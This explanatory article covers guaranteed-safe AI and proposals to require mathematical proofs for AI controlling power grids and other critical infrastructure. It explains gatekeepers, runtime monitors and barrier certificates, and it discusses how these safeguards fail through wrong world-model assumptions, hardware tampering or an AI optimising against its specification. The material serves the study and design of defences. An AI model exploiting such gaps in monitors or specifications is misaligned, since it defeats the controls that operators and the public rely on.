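# Reserving verified AI for critical infrastructure and other high-stakes uses

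## What does it mean to reserve verified AI for high-stakes uses?

Reserving verified AI for high-stakes uses is an AI safety strategy that would require a mathematical proof of safety before an AI system could run something like a power grid, but would not require one for AI systems elsewhere. For example, a system that decides, second by second, which batteries to charge and which power stations to bring on could not act until a separate program had checked a proof that voltage would stay within limits. In the same country, a general-purpose assistant that drafts letters, writes software and answers medical questions for millions of people could operate without any proof of safety, though its developer may have tested it at length. Researchers disagree about how much this strategy would reduce the worst risks from AI, given that the assistant is more capable than the grid system and has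 far more users.

Verified AI means an AI system, or the safeguards around it, that comes with a checked mathematical proof that it meets a stated safety requirement under stated assumptions. For example, a power grid's controller may be a neural network that nobody can interpret, and the proof may cover only a gatekeeper, a checked component that blocks any action that might break the requirement. A simple, trusted backup controller can then take over. Formal verification is the general term for proving mathematically, rather than by testing, that a system meets its specification.

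The research programme that seeks such guarantees is called guaranteed-safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines it by three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of the surroundings in which the AI acts. For a grid, it would include equations for how voltage and frequency respond when a power station fails, along with a range of weather and demand. A safety specification states formally what must not happen, or how improbable it must be, e.g. that voltage never falls below a set level. A verifier establishes that the AI meets the specification, given the world model. The guarantee can be an absolute proof, a sound upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification or, where even that is out of reach, an estimate that converges on such a limit as the computation runs longer. Each kind of guarantee holds for the real grid only as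 far as the world model is right.

A high-stakes niche is a sector or use in which one failure could cause mass harm, and for which someone has proposed stricter rules on AI. Power grids, water supply and laboratories that synthesise DNA are the usual examples. A frontier system is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, such as the successive models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A frontier system could be used in a high-stakes niche, since only rules, caution or cost would stop a utility from putting one in its control room.

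### Three versions of the strategy

People who favour verified AI in critical sectors can mean quite different things by it.

The strictest version is exclusive use, in which only verified AI may operate inside the niche. For example, a regulator might forbid any AI from switching circuits on the transmission network unless it has a valid proof. Exclusive use reduces catastrophic risk only if an AI inside the niche would otherwise have caused the catastrophe. The rule also has to change what operators do. A utility that would have kept its human controllers anyway gains no safety from a ban on unverified AI, and if proofs make it comfortable enough to automate, the grid ends up with more AI than before. Unverified AI also has to be kept out of the niche, which is difficult when the engineers who maintain the controller ask a general-purpose assistant to write their code.

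Hardening instead uses verified software and equipment to protect the niche against attack or error from outside, and the niche may contain no AI. David Dalrymple, who led the work on the definition above, gave an example in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the British public research funder where he set up a programme on such guarantees. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent signals over dedicated wires. These connections now run over the internet, and he proposed a formally verified firewall to guard them. Hardening reduces catastrophic risk if it covers enough of the equipment that an attacker cannot go round the verified part, and if it arrives before AI systems get good enough at attacking the rest. Its great attraction is that frontier developers need not agree to anything. But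 it does not help in a disaster that never touches the protected equipment, such as the release of a pathogen from a laboratory that nobody knew about.

The beachhead version treats the high-stakes niche as a first market. Utilities or drug companies pay for verified AI while it is still expensive, the tools improve, and verified systems can eventually compete in ordinary markets. In *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan for the ARIA programme, Dalrymple (2024) hoped that one convincing demonstration in a narrow domain would lead to a scientific consensus, which would then lead rivals in frontier AI to cooperate. He thought those rivals would have to believe that the safe route took less than 15 years and yielded more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way. How dangerous the niche is hardly matters for this purpose. His list of possible demonstrations included electricity grids,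 supply chains and clinical trials, but also the allocation of 5G radio channels, where mistakes would mostly cause dropped calls. A beachhead does need tools that also work for later customers, and enough demand from those customers.

Suppose that by 2032 every AI controller on the British grid carries a valid proof. Exclusive use has then achieved its aim, but an intruder could still black out a city by using a frontier system to find a flaw in an old substation relay that nobody hardened. The developers of frontier systems may also have carried on as before, because a proof about voltage was of no use to them. Conversely, a verified firewall could keep out every intruder while an unverified controller behind it makes a fatal mistake. Evidence for one version of the strategy is therefore weak evidence for the others, and an advocate who switches between them will make the strategy look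 better supported than it is.

### Why start in a niche?

The plainest reason is that verification takes so much labour. Programmers have built a complete operating-system kernel, seL4, and proved properties of it, but even Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), who are enthusiastic about the method, call the effort "gargantuan" in *Provably safe systems*. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that proving even fairly simple properties of software takes highly specialised labour. They expect AI to take over much of that labour, and they expect later systems to take less work to check once good specifications exist. Until then, it makes sense to reserve proofs for systems whose failure would do the most harm.

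The safety property to be proved is also easier to specify for a physical control system than for a chatbot. Engineers who design automatic controllers routinely specify that a robot must not collide with anything, or that a drone must stay inside a given region. Dalrymple and colleagues contrast this with requiring that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, so the world model would have to be very detailed, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A power grid has known physics and numerical limits. Weather and customer behavior also affect it, but engineers can at least put ranges on those.

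High-stakes industries also have buyers who are used to proving that their products are safe. Aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices already have to pass exceptionally strict certification, so their makers have budgets and staff for producing evidence of safety. Chatbot companies compete with others that offer no proof of safety, and their customers have not asked for it.

### Dalrymple's case for the grid

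*How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) makes the fullest argument for a single sector. Dalrymple wrote it after two failures within weeks of each other: a ten-hour blackout across Spain and Portugal, with at least eight deaths, and a substation fire that shut Heathrow for a day and led to more than 1,300 cancelled flights.

Grid operators keep reserve power stations running at part load to cover a sudden shortfall, and they often leave coal or gas plants on when wind and sun are plentiful, because those plants are more predictable. They don't know in detail how close a blackout is, so they err on the side of caution, and renewable energy goes to waste. Dalrymple puts the cost of balancing Britain's grid at over £3 billion a year. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) gives £7 billion for 2022/3, so the figure presumably depends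 on the year and on what is counted. Even on the lower figure, a 1% saving would be worth £30 million a year, about twice the annual budget of the ARIA programme (£59 million over four years).

He argues that an AI controller that continuously tracked weather, demand and equipment condition could run the grid with less waste and respond to faults in milliseconds. He thinks the obstacle is showing that the controller is safe, more than making it capable. Tests cover only a tiny fraction of the situations a grid can face. His example is a transformer that overheats in an unexpected heatwave just as cloud cuts the output of renewables, a combination no tester thought to include. Repairs after a failed test can also create new dangers. If engineers add a rule against shutting down a power plant at times of high demand, it may block a necessary emergency shutdown. And passing every test doesn't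 guarantee how the controller will behave when several substations fail at once during a cyberattack.

In his alternative, people who know the grid first use AI to help turn requirements such as "never let voltage drop below X level" into equations. A frontier system then helps produce a narrow controller for that particular grid, along with a proof that the controller's actions will keep the chosen quantities within bounds under every operating condition in the model. The operator may deploy the controller only if the proof passes a separate proof-checker. After deployment, monitors compare the real grid with the model's assumptions. He has in mind the standard used in nuclear power, where a system must often have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dangerous failure per year.

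Dalrymple argues convincingly that tests fall short, but he gives less support for the claim that such a controller would have prevented either accident. When he wrote, the Spanish authorities were still investigating, and his own researchers were still developing the mathematical languages that the proofs would need. He blames AI for neither failure, and mostly argues for putting AI where there is little of it now. A verified controller might make the grid cheaper and more reliable, which would be well worth having, without changing the risks from AI itself. His case applies to catastrophic AI risk only if utilities would otherwise install unverified AI or if the verification methods would spread.

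### Who wants what

Nora Ammann, who now directs the ARIA programme, has shifted its emphasis towards making society more resilient. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, she judges a timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme will start with cybersecurity and move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. The aim is now more to harden these sectors than to establish a beachhead for wider use, though she still hopes others will carry the tools into new domains after the programme ends.

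Tegmark and Omohundro want to require proof from powerful AI in general, not only in particular sectors, and to enforce this with chips that would not run a program without a proof of compliance. They would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then move to the chips that run advanced AI and the factories that make those chips. They include the chips partly because controlling them could slow the advance of frontier systems. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argues that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks), should be illegal without quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without figures on its side effects.

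*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes limiting general systems directly. Aguirre thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He calls AI that doesn't combine all three Tool AI, and thinks it could deliver most of what people want from AI, including in medicine and science, while people stay in control. To keep developers from combining all three, governments would track the computation used to train and run AI and cap both uses by law and through security features built into chips. Developers who did so anyway would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless, while developers of more limited systems would have a safe harbour from it. Under tiered regulation, the most capable systems would need extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone developed or deployed them, and specialised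 systems would get oversight in proportion to their risk.

Aguirre's proposal nearly reverses the burden of proof under exclusive use. Exclusive use requires a proof for the narrow grid controller but not for the general assistant. Aguirre would demand the most from the general system, and a modest controller might need no formal proof at all. A government could adopt both policies. If the caps held, they, rather than exclusive use, would remove much of the worry about frontier systems outside the niche. But the caps also require political will, which Aguirre himself says is missing.

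Others doubt that proofs will cover the risks that matter. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, welcomes verified software wherever it works well. But in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk that gives only his personal views, he predicts that it will not beat machine learning at what machine learning does best, so somebody will still have to deal with the risks of whatever isn't verified. He also considers Tool AI unstable, because a user can turn a tool into an agent simply by asking it which action to take, passing the answer to a robot and repeating. This objection seems to me to hardly affect Aguirre's narrow controllers, because the loop adds autonomy but no generality, and a grid controller in a loop still has knowledge only of the grid. The objection is much stronger against tools that are already general, like the assistants that millions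 of people use.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, expects no strong guarantees against the gravest AI threats, because they involve human bodies and minds that nobody can model precisely. He still thinks verified code will be worth having as AI comes to run power plants and water treatment. He would trust a proof that the controller's program has no bugs, but not a proof that the lights will stay on, which is closer to what Dalrymple wants. Their larger disagreement is about where the danger lies. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the exposure of critical infrastructure to cyberattack may be among the biggest routes to catastrophe today. Dickson is concerned with loss of control over AI, engineered viruses and disinformation, and a proof about a substation would not stop the last two.

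## How is an AI controller verified, and what does the proof leave out?

Engineers can verify an AI controller in two main ways. They can prove something about the neural network itself, such as that its output stays within certain limits for every input in a given range. Or they can leave the network unverified and prove that the equipment around it will step in before it does any damage. Proofs about the network are only practical for fairly small networks, while a proof about the surrounding equipment can hold regardless of which AI is used. Concluding from either kind of proof that a power grid is safe requires further assumptions about the physical world, and much of the disagreement about verified AI is over how good those assumptions can be.

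### Proving that a network stays within limits

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple steps. In the kind that verifiers handle best, each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results, and passes on the total if it is positive, or passes on zero otherwise. Engineers call this last step a ReLU. Testing runs the calculation for one input at a time, while a verifier works out what the network could output for every input in a region at once.

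Suppose a toy network takes a number x between −1 and 1. One neuron passes on x when x is positive, another passes on −x when −x is positive, and the output is their sum. An engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. The verifier starts by calculating a range for each neuron, a step called bound propagation. Both ranges are 0 to 1, so the output must lie between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose because it includes the case where both neurons reach 1 together, although x and −x can never both be positive. The verifier therefore splits the input region in half, a method called branch and bound. If x is between −1 and 0, the neuron for x gives 0 and the output is at most 1. If x is between 0 and 1, the neuron for −x gives 0 and the output is again at most 1. The two halves cover every possible input, so the engineer has a proof without testing individual inputs.

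Large networks are hard to verify because of splitting. Every neuron that could be either on or off may double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could mean 2^300 cases. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) calls this exponential growth a major obstacle for automated provers. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced an algorithm that puts off most of the splitting. It searches for a counterexample, an input in the region that would make the network break the property. If none exists, the property holds. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the algorithm writes the network as linear formulas plus one rule per ReLU, and temporarily lets a neuron's input and output violate that rule. It then repairs the violations and splits a neuron into cases only when necessary, which often it isn't.

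The historical test was ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. A prototype used neural networks with only five inputs, which describe where the two aircraft are and how they are moving. The verifier Reluplex proved safety properties of these networks, which were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods could handle. One such property might be that the network never advises a turn towards the other aircraft when it is within a given range of distances and angles. The proof covers only the network's advice. Whether the aircraft miss each other also depends on the sensors, the wind and the other pilot. Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that without a world model, a verifier can only relate a network's inputs to its outputs, while people usually care about outcomes.

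Verification tools have improved a lot since then. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a yearly contest in which teams run their tools on the same set of problems. These are some of the networks in the 2025 edition:

| Network | Parameters (adjustable numbers) | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 |
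| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Power-flow prediction | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 |

Research groups, including some of the competing teams, proposed these networks as problems. A tool scores nothing on a problem it can't settle in time, so a network can appear in the table without anyone having verified it. The questions about the largest network are narrow, such as whether changing one pixel of a particular photograph could change the label. The control problems, which test whether a whole system stays stable or safe, involve networks of a few thousand parameters at most.

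The vision transformers are a warning about verifying chatbots, which use the same basic design. Their proposers cut them to two or three layers to make verification feasible, and the shrunken networks classify only about 60% of pictures correctly. The tools then try to prove that a classification survives a change of 1/255 in the brightness of each pixel. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that even a very small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. The questions differ more than the parameter counts do (138 million is about a twentieth of three billion). No entry in the contest tests anything like "will this model ever help someone attack a substation?", and nobody knows how to write that question as a range of numbers.

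He also objects that verifiers' conclusions are irrelevant because they treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact. This is a fair complaint about any tool that ignores rounding, but the problem looks fixable. PyRAT, which came third in the 2025 contest, accounts for rounding.

The power-flow problem is the closest to Dalrymple's grid. Grid operators must work out how much each power station should generate to meet demand without breaking any limits, and a neural network can predict the answer. As demand varies around a known case, the verifier checks how badly the prediction could violate four kinds of constraint: the balance of power at each node, the capacity of each line, the range of each generator and the voltage. The contest's format for specifications doesn't support sines or cosines, so the proposers built the grid's equations into the network as extra layers. They acknowledge that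 the variations in demand don't exactly match physical laws. Even a successful proof would therefore cover only predictions near one load profile, in a model of the grid that isn't quite physically accurate.

*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) summarises research priorities that more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed at a conference on AI safety. It states that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems will behave, but suggests that formal verification could be applied to the code that an AI writes, the software around it and the measures that contain it.

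### Proving that the backup will arrive in time

If the AI is too big to verify, engineers can put it inside a simplex architecture, which combines a gatekeeper, a backup controller and a runtime monitor that watches the plant. The gatekeeper allows any action that would leave the plant in a state from which the backup could still keep it safe, even if the action isn't a good one. Otherwise, the backup takes over. The operator can replace the AI with a newer one and keep the same proof, as long as the rest of the architecture stays the same.

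A gatekeeper would be a big practical advantage for grids because the operator wouldn't need to know how each control system works. Manufacturers of solar inverters and batteries keep bringing out new ones. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) points out that grid operators may be unable to verify each one, and that manufacturers may not want to reveal how their algorithms work.

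Suppose a reservoir overflows if it holds more than 100 units of water. An AI operates the inlet valve, which lets in at most 6 units a minute. The backup controller can only close the valve, which takes 3 minutes. A monitor, which also serves as the gatekeeper here, reads the level once a minute. It lets the AI act for one more minute only if the level is at most 76. Otherwise the backup closes the valve and keeps it shut until the level is back to 76 or below.

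The number 76 comes from the worst case. The AI could spend its minute filling the reservoir at full speed, which adds 6 units. The backup would then start closing the valve, but water might keep coming in at full speed until the valve was completely shut, which adds another 18. A reservoir that started at 76 would then be at 100.

The proof that the reservoir never overflows is an induction, meaning that it shows that the system starts safe and that each step keeps it safe:

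- At the start, the level is at most 76 and the AI has control.
- Whenever the AI gets a minute of control, the level begins that minute at 76 or less, so it ends at 82 or less.
- If the level is still at most 76, the AI gets another minute and the same argument applies again.
- If the level is between 76 and 82, the backup takes over, and the water peaks at no more than 82 + 18 = 100.
- Once the valve is shut, the level cannot rise. The AI gets control back only at 76 or below, which is where the argument began.

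So the reservoir never overflows, however long the system runs. The argument doesn't depend on how the AI works, so it holds whether the AI is a frontier system, is broken, or is trying to flood the valley.

Engineers usually write this kind of argument as a barrier certificate, which is a formula that assigns a number to every state of the plant, with a limit that the number can never exceed. For the reservoir, the number could be the current level plus 6 times the minutes that the backup would need to shut the valve. This is the highest level that the water could reach if the backup took over immediately, and the limit is 100. The formula has to pass three checks. First, every starting state must be within the limit, which holds because 76 + 18 = 94. Second, every state in which the reservoir is overflowing must be above the limit, which holds because the number is never smaller than the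 level. Third, no step that the rules allow may take the number over the limit. A minute of AI control can raise the level from 76 to 82 at most, and 82 + 18 is exactly 100. While the valve is closing, each minute adds at most 6 to the level and takes 6 off the other part, so the total doesn't go up.

With a barrier certificate, checking a single step is enough for all time, so nobody has to simulate the future. Finding a formula that works for a real plant can be very hard, but an AI can do the search without being trusted, because the resulting proof can be checked. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a program for checking formal proofs can be as short as a few hundred lines.

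### The valve that takes four minutes

Now suppose the valve has rusted and takes 4 minutes to close. The level can reach 76 + 6 + 24 = 106, so the reservoir can overflow. No proof-checker could have caught this, because every line of the proof follows correctly from the assumption that the valve closes in 3 minutes.

The same thing can happen if the level sensor reads 5 units too low, if heavy rain adds water that never passed through the inlet, or if an attacker tampers with the monitor's hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people have hacked some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their chips. The specification can also be incomplete. An AI that keeps the valve shut all summer will never cause an overflow, but the town will run out of water.

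Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only moves the safety problem, because someone now has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't matter. Dickson makes a similar point with the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers formally verified that its software wouldn't fail because of internal bugs, but they proved nothing about whether it would land safely.

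They are clearly right that the difficulty moves, but the proof still helps if what remains is easier to check. With the proof, the operator of the reservoir has to worry about how long a valve takes to close, which anyone can measure with a stopwatch, rather than about everything an enormous neural network might do. The proof also provides most of the list that Hatfield-Dodds wants, since each assumption in it is something that could go wrong. But if the AI were a chatbot, the question would shift from how the chatbot behaves to how people respond to it, which is no easier to answer.

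Ammann, who co-wrote the paper with Dalrymple and others, has three replies to this kind of objection, and the reservoir is a good test of each.

Her main reply is that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It can be a conservative over-approximation, which allows for everything the real plant could do and probably some things it couldn't. If the engineers know only that the valve takes between 3 and 5 minutes to close, they assume 5, and the AI loses control at 64, because 64 + 6 + 30 = 100. The rusty valve then causes no trouble. But more cautious assumptions leave the AI less room to act. If a storm could also raise the inflow to 8 units a minute, the limit falls to 52, and nearly half of the reservoir is off-limits to the AI. If the inflow could reach 20, there is no safe limit, since even an empty reservoir could overflow before the valve closed. A very cautious model can always make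 the proof go through, but in some plants the only AI that passes is one that never acts. The proof also still depends on someone knowing that 5 minutes really is the maximum.

She also suggests proving safety over short periods and renewing the proof as the system runs. If the monitor checked the level every 10 seconds, the AI could add only 1 unit between checks and could keep control up to 81. This makes the reservoir more useful. With the rust, however, the level could still reach 106 (81 + 1 + 24), because more frequent checks reduce the uncertainty about the AI but don't correct the mistake about the backup.

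Small errors also add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is safe in the model will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n over n steps. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong each minute, the formula guarantees only a 59% chance of a safe year (525,600 minutes). Dalrymple has in mind a nuclear-style standard for the grid, with less than 1 chance in 10,000 of a dangerous failure per year. To guarantee that, the chance of error would have to be about 1 in 5 billion per minute. The real system might do much better than the formula, because most errors in a model are harmless, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

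Ammann's remaining reply is monitoring. A runtime monitor can compare the plant with the world model and hand control to the backup when they don't match. Suppose the inflow rises to 8 units a minute when the level is 60. A minute later the level is 68, which is impossible under the model, so the backup takes over and the water peaks at 92. If the same thing happens at 76, the level reaches 84 before the backup takes over, and the water peaks at 108. So the monitor helps only if enough margin is left when it detects the mismatch. The slow valve is a worse problem, because the monitor can detect it only when the valve closes, which may be the first time it is needed. The remedy, which has little to do with AI, is to close the valve every week and time it.

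A monitor is useful even when the system comes with a guarantee, because it checks the assumptions that the proof takes as given. In their sketch of a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues include monitors that check whether the car is still in the conditions that its world model covers. If it isn't, a backup takes over with a smaller set of safety rules and weaker assumptions about the surroundings. This seems like the right design, because a backup that depends on the same assumptions as the AI's proof will fail at the same moment.

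A proof can encourage operators to leave less margin for error, a danger that neither side says much about. Part of the economic case for a verified grid controller is that it would let operators run closer to the limit, with fewer power stations in reserve. Without a proof, an operator might have stopped filling the reservoir at 50, where even a valve that took 8 minutes would have done no harm, but the proof makes 76 look safe. An AI rewarded for storing water will also keep the level near 76 all day, so an error that would rarely matter under a human operator matters all the time. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise a version of this when they warn that a specification needs to be very accurate if the AI is good at optimising against it.

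They also argue that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that using a world model at least means writing them down. This is true, and a good reason to prefer a proof with stated assumptions to a test with hidden ones. They argue less convincingly that if AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be a serious danger, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That may show that an AI could have such a model, but not that people could read and check it. In their own ranking of world models, a learned black-box simulator is near the bottom, well below models that human experts have fully audited.

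### What researchers have certified on power systems

Barrier certificates are easy to construct for toy reservoirs but much harder for a grid, which has thousands of connected parts, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parts. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) solve this problem for one class of systems. They train a neural network as the barrier certificate and, if the plant needs a controller, train a second network as the controller at the same time.

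The method of Alavi and colleagues relies on monotonicity, which means that raising any quantity now never lowers any quantity later. For example, given the same inflow, a reservoir that is fuller now will also be fuller in a minute, so if a level of 76 is safe, there is no need to check 40. The researchers divide the possible states into boxes and check only the extreme corners of each box. If the training error reaches exactly zero, the certificate holds for every state, including those between the samples. Training may never reach zero error, in which case they have no certificate.

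The tests used networks of oscillators with the layouts of standard test grids. Each oscillator has an angle, and the angles must stay close together, much as the generators on a grid must turn in step. All angles start at 11.25 degrees or less, and the certificate must show that none ever passes 22.5 degrees. For the largest grid layout, with 13,659 oscillators, the method took 787 seconds on average and needed 13,666 queries to a simulator. In a separate test with 9,000 oscillators that all influenced one another, certifying a learned controller took 396 seconds.

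They compared the method with two others. One, which looks for counterexamples, had not converged after 12 hours. The other, which relies on a limit to how sharply the system's behaviour can change between samples, ran out of memory and would have needed at least on the order of 2^13,659 samples. Both had already failed on a predator–prey model with only three variables, and neither uses monotonicity, so the comparison mostly shows how valuable that assumption is when it holds.

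Monotonicity is a strong assumption for a real grid, and Alavi and colleagues take it as given. They also treat the simulator as the truth, so it has the same role as the three-minute valve. The oscillators are much simpler than power stations. The method also requires every state above an unsafe one to be unsafe. That suits an overloaded line, but voltage can be too high or too low. The researchers point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, which often makes the same tools usable, though the experiments on grid layouts didn't need this.

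Work on more realistic models covers far smaller grids. *Power System CBFs* (2026) describes an analysis of stability after a disturbance, varying renewable output and voltage limits on a standard 30-node test grid, without simplifying the model. It also describes a controller that learns by trial and error, with a barrier certificate filtering its actions to keep frequency and voltage within limits. This is the gatekeeper arrangement, but the certificate is itself a neural network and can be trusted only as far as it has been checked. A national grid needs both size and realism, but researchers can currently handle either 13,659 nodes with a simple model or 30 with a realistic one.

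Grid operators in the United States, Britain and Australia are considering such filters, according to *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research*, but there is little research on how the filters would fit into existing grids and electricity markets. One worry is that a filter might stop a battery from supporting the grid's frequency. As with the reservoir, caution would leave capacity unused, but here caution in one device could make the whole system less safe.

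### Which niches suit the method

Besides known physics and numerical limits, the method needs a backup that is safe and quick enough. In normal conditions, grid dispatch (deciding how much each power station should generate over the next minutes or hours) has one. If the AI's plan fails the check, the operator can use a conventional plan that keeps more power stations in reserve, which costs more but avoids blackouts. When several substations have failed at once, however, there may be no safe plan to fall back on, and a gatekeeper that can only reject plans is of little help. Routine operation is therefore the easiest part of running the grid to verify, although Dalrymple's case for using verified AI on the grid began with blackouts.

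People are part of the grid too. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to model them by a set of possible behaviours, and to require a proof that holds for every behaviour in the set. For electricity demand, the set is just a range of numbers, and a fairly narrow one, because the total demand of a million households is predictable even though nobody knows when any one of them will put the kettle on. The method works much less well for a single engineer in a control room, who might do almost anything.

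Verification breaks down almost completely for conversation. If the set of possible reactions to a message includes every way a person might misuse it or be misled by it, hardly any message will pass, but if the set leaves some out, the guarantee won't cover the cases that matter. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a model of human behaviour that was both accurate and understandable would probably amount to artificial general intelligence. A conversation also has no backup controller, because nobody can make a person forget what they have read. Ammann considers the approach unpromising for chatbots.

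Most of biology is out of reach for a different reason. The laws of physics are known well enough, but as Dalrymple and colleagues observe, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that can't be derived from physics alone. Dickson notes that in 2022 a leading simulation of a single cell, chosen for its simplicity, covered 20 minutes of the cell's life, whereas predicting the harm from a new virus might mean simulating a whole body for years. Advocates answer that a cruder check can be enough, such as a DNA synthesiser that refuses to make anything on a list of known pathogens. The method also suits a few medical devices. An infusion pump can be proven never to deliver more than a set dose per hour, which is almost the same problem as the reservoir, but a doctor must still judge whether that dose is safe for the patient.

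## What AI already runs in grids, laboratories, hospitals and banks?

Power grids, hospitals and banks already use a lot of AI, but mostly to advise people who then make the decision. The evidence that this AI is safe comes from tests, suppliers' assurances and comparisons with older products, and almost never from mathematical proof.

A rule that reserved these sectors for verified AI would apply to very different systems. Many are narrow statistical models that do one job, such as predicting tomorrow's demand for electricity. Others are general-purpose models inside a product that a regulator or an employer has approved, such as an assistant that searches a grid operator's manuals. Staff can also use public chatbots that neither has approved.

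### Grids

Engineers have used AI in energy systems for decades, as Kroposki (2025) notes in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a talk from a US government laboratory. Most of this AI has not directly controlled grid equipment. *Here, at last*, from the industry conference DISTRIBUTECH, describes earlier products as customer chatbots, forecasting and other low-risk applications.

In July 2025 the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid, began piloting a generative AI tool called Genie. Smart Energy International (2025), in *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry*, reported this as a first for a US grid operator. Genie helps with requests for outages, which take equipment out of service, for example to repair a line. Someone has to check each request against operating procedures that fill hundreds of PDFs.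 According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, Genie is meant to find the three most relevant documents for each of, say, 200 outages, and the key paragraphs in them. It doesn't predict anything or operate any equipment. According to Energy Central, the plan was to test each of Genie's AI agents separately and deploy the whole tool only if it saved time without making the grid less reliable.

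This deployment is about as cautious as one can be, but its advice can still cause an accident. If the crucial warning is in a fourth document, an operator who would once have searched the whole library might read only the three suggested, approve the outage and overload a neighbouring line. A rule that only forbade unverified AI from switching circuits would not apply, because the AI only suggested documents.

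In an April 2026 presentation, EPRI (2026), the American electricity industry's research institute, listed its own similar tools for grid engineers, which manage alarms, display weather forecasts and automate planning studies. Alarms are an obvious target because even ordinary weather can set off a great many at once. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents another alarm tool, which runs on the operator's own premises. That should let the operator decide when the model changes, which matters a great deal in banking, as we'll see. These presentations show what researchers are building, but not how many control rooms use it.

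EPRI also has a project to speed up unit commitment, the problem of deciding which power stations to turn on and when. This may be the best opportunity to use verified AI on the grid today. Finding a cheap schedule for hundreds of power stations is hard, but checking one is much easier because a program can add up the planned output and compare each station with its limits. An operator could therefore let an AI propose schedules and have a gatekeeper reject any that fail these checks.

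### Hospitals

Medicine has the best public record of AI use, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists the AI-enabled devices it has authorised for sale. Mesko, in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counts 1,614 of them, up from 1,451 a year earlier. Radiology accounts for 1,230. A typical device examines a scan and flags one kind of finding, such as a suspected fracture, for a doctor to review.

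The count is approximate. As the consultancy IntuitionLabs explains, the list includes devices whose public summaries use AI-related terms, and the FDA warns that the list isn't comprehensive. It was last updated on 4 September 2026, but the most recent decision on it dates from 29 June.

Mesko says that none of the authorised devices used generative AI as of September 2026, but this is hard to confirm from the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* alone. As of a 2025 version of the list, the FDA was still working out how to identify devices that contain large language models, and was encouraging manufacturers to disclose the relevant information. A device could contain a large language model without this being clear from its summary.

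Generative products are coming. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes two tools, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, that draft a report on a chest X-ray for a radiologist to review. Both received "breakthrough" status in 2026, which is meant to help with development and review but doesn't permit sale. They would be harder to supervise than the older devices. A radiologist can look at a spot that a device has wrongly marked as a fracture and disagree, but nothing in a fluent draft would show that it had left out a small tumour.

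None of the usual routes to authorisation amounts to formal verification. According to Mesko, 1,553 of the 1,614 devices came through a process called 510(k), in which a manufacturer shows that its device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. Only 21 went through premarket approval, the strictest route, which requires clinical evidence. For generative devices, the FDA (2026) has floated an assessment loosely modelled on how doctors are trained and evaluated, but in November it was still developing its policy, as Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

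Nobody knows how to define, as a condition on pixels, what makes a shadow a tumour. Manufacturers therefore can't prove that the answer is medically correct, and it would be unfair to blame them for the lack of proofs.

### Banks

Finance has adopted general-purpose models fastest. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate British finance, published their fourth survey of AI in October 2026. According to *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey*, by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), 86% of the 196 firms that responded use AI, up from 75% in 2024. Generative AI makes up 56% of the AI systems they reported. In 2024, foundation models (large models that can be adapted to many tasks) made up 17% of reported uses.

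The trend is known less precisely than these comparisons suggest. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed between surveys, and that most of the detailed results come from only 105 firms. The results also don't describe the whole sector. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but a rise from 17% to 56% is large enough that a real increase seems very likely.

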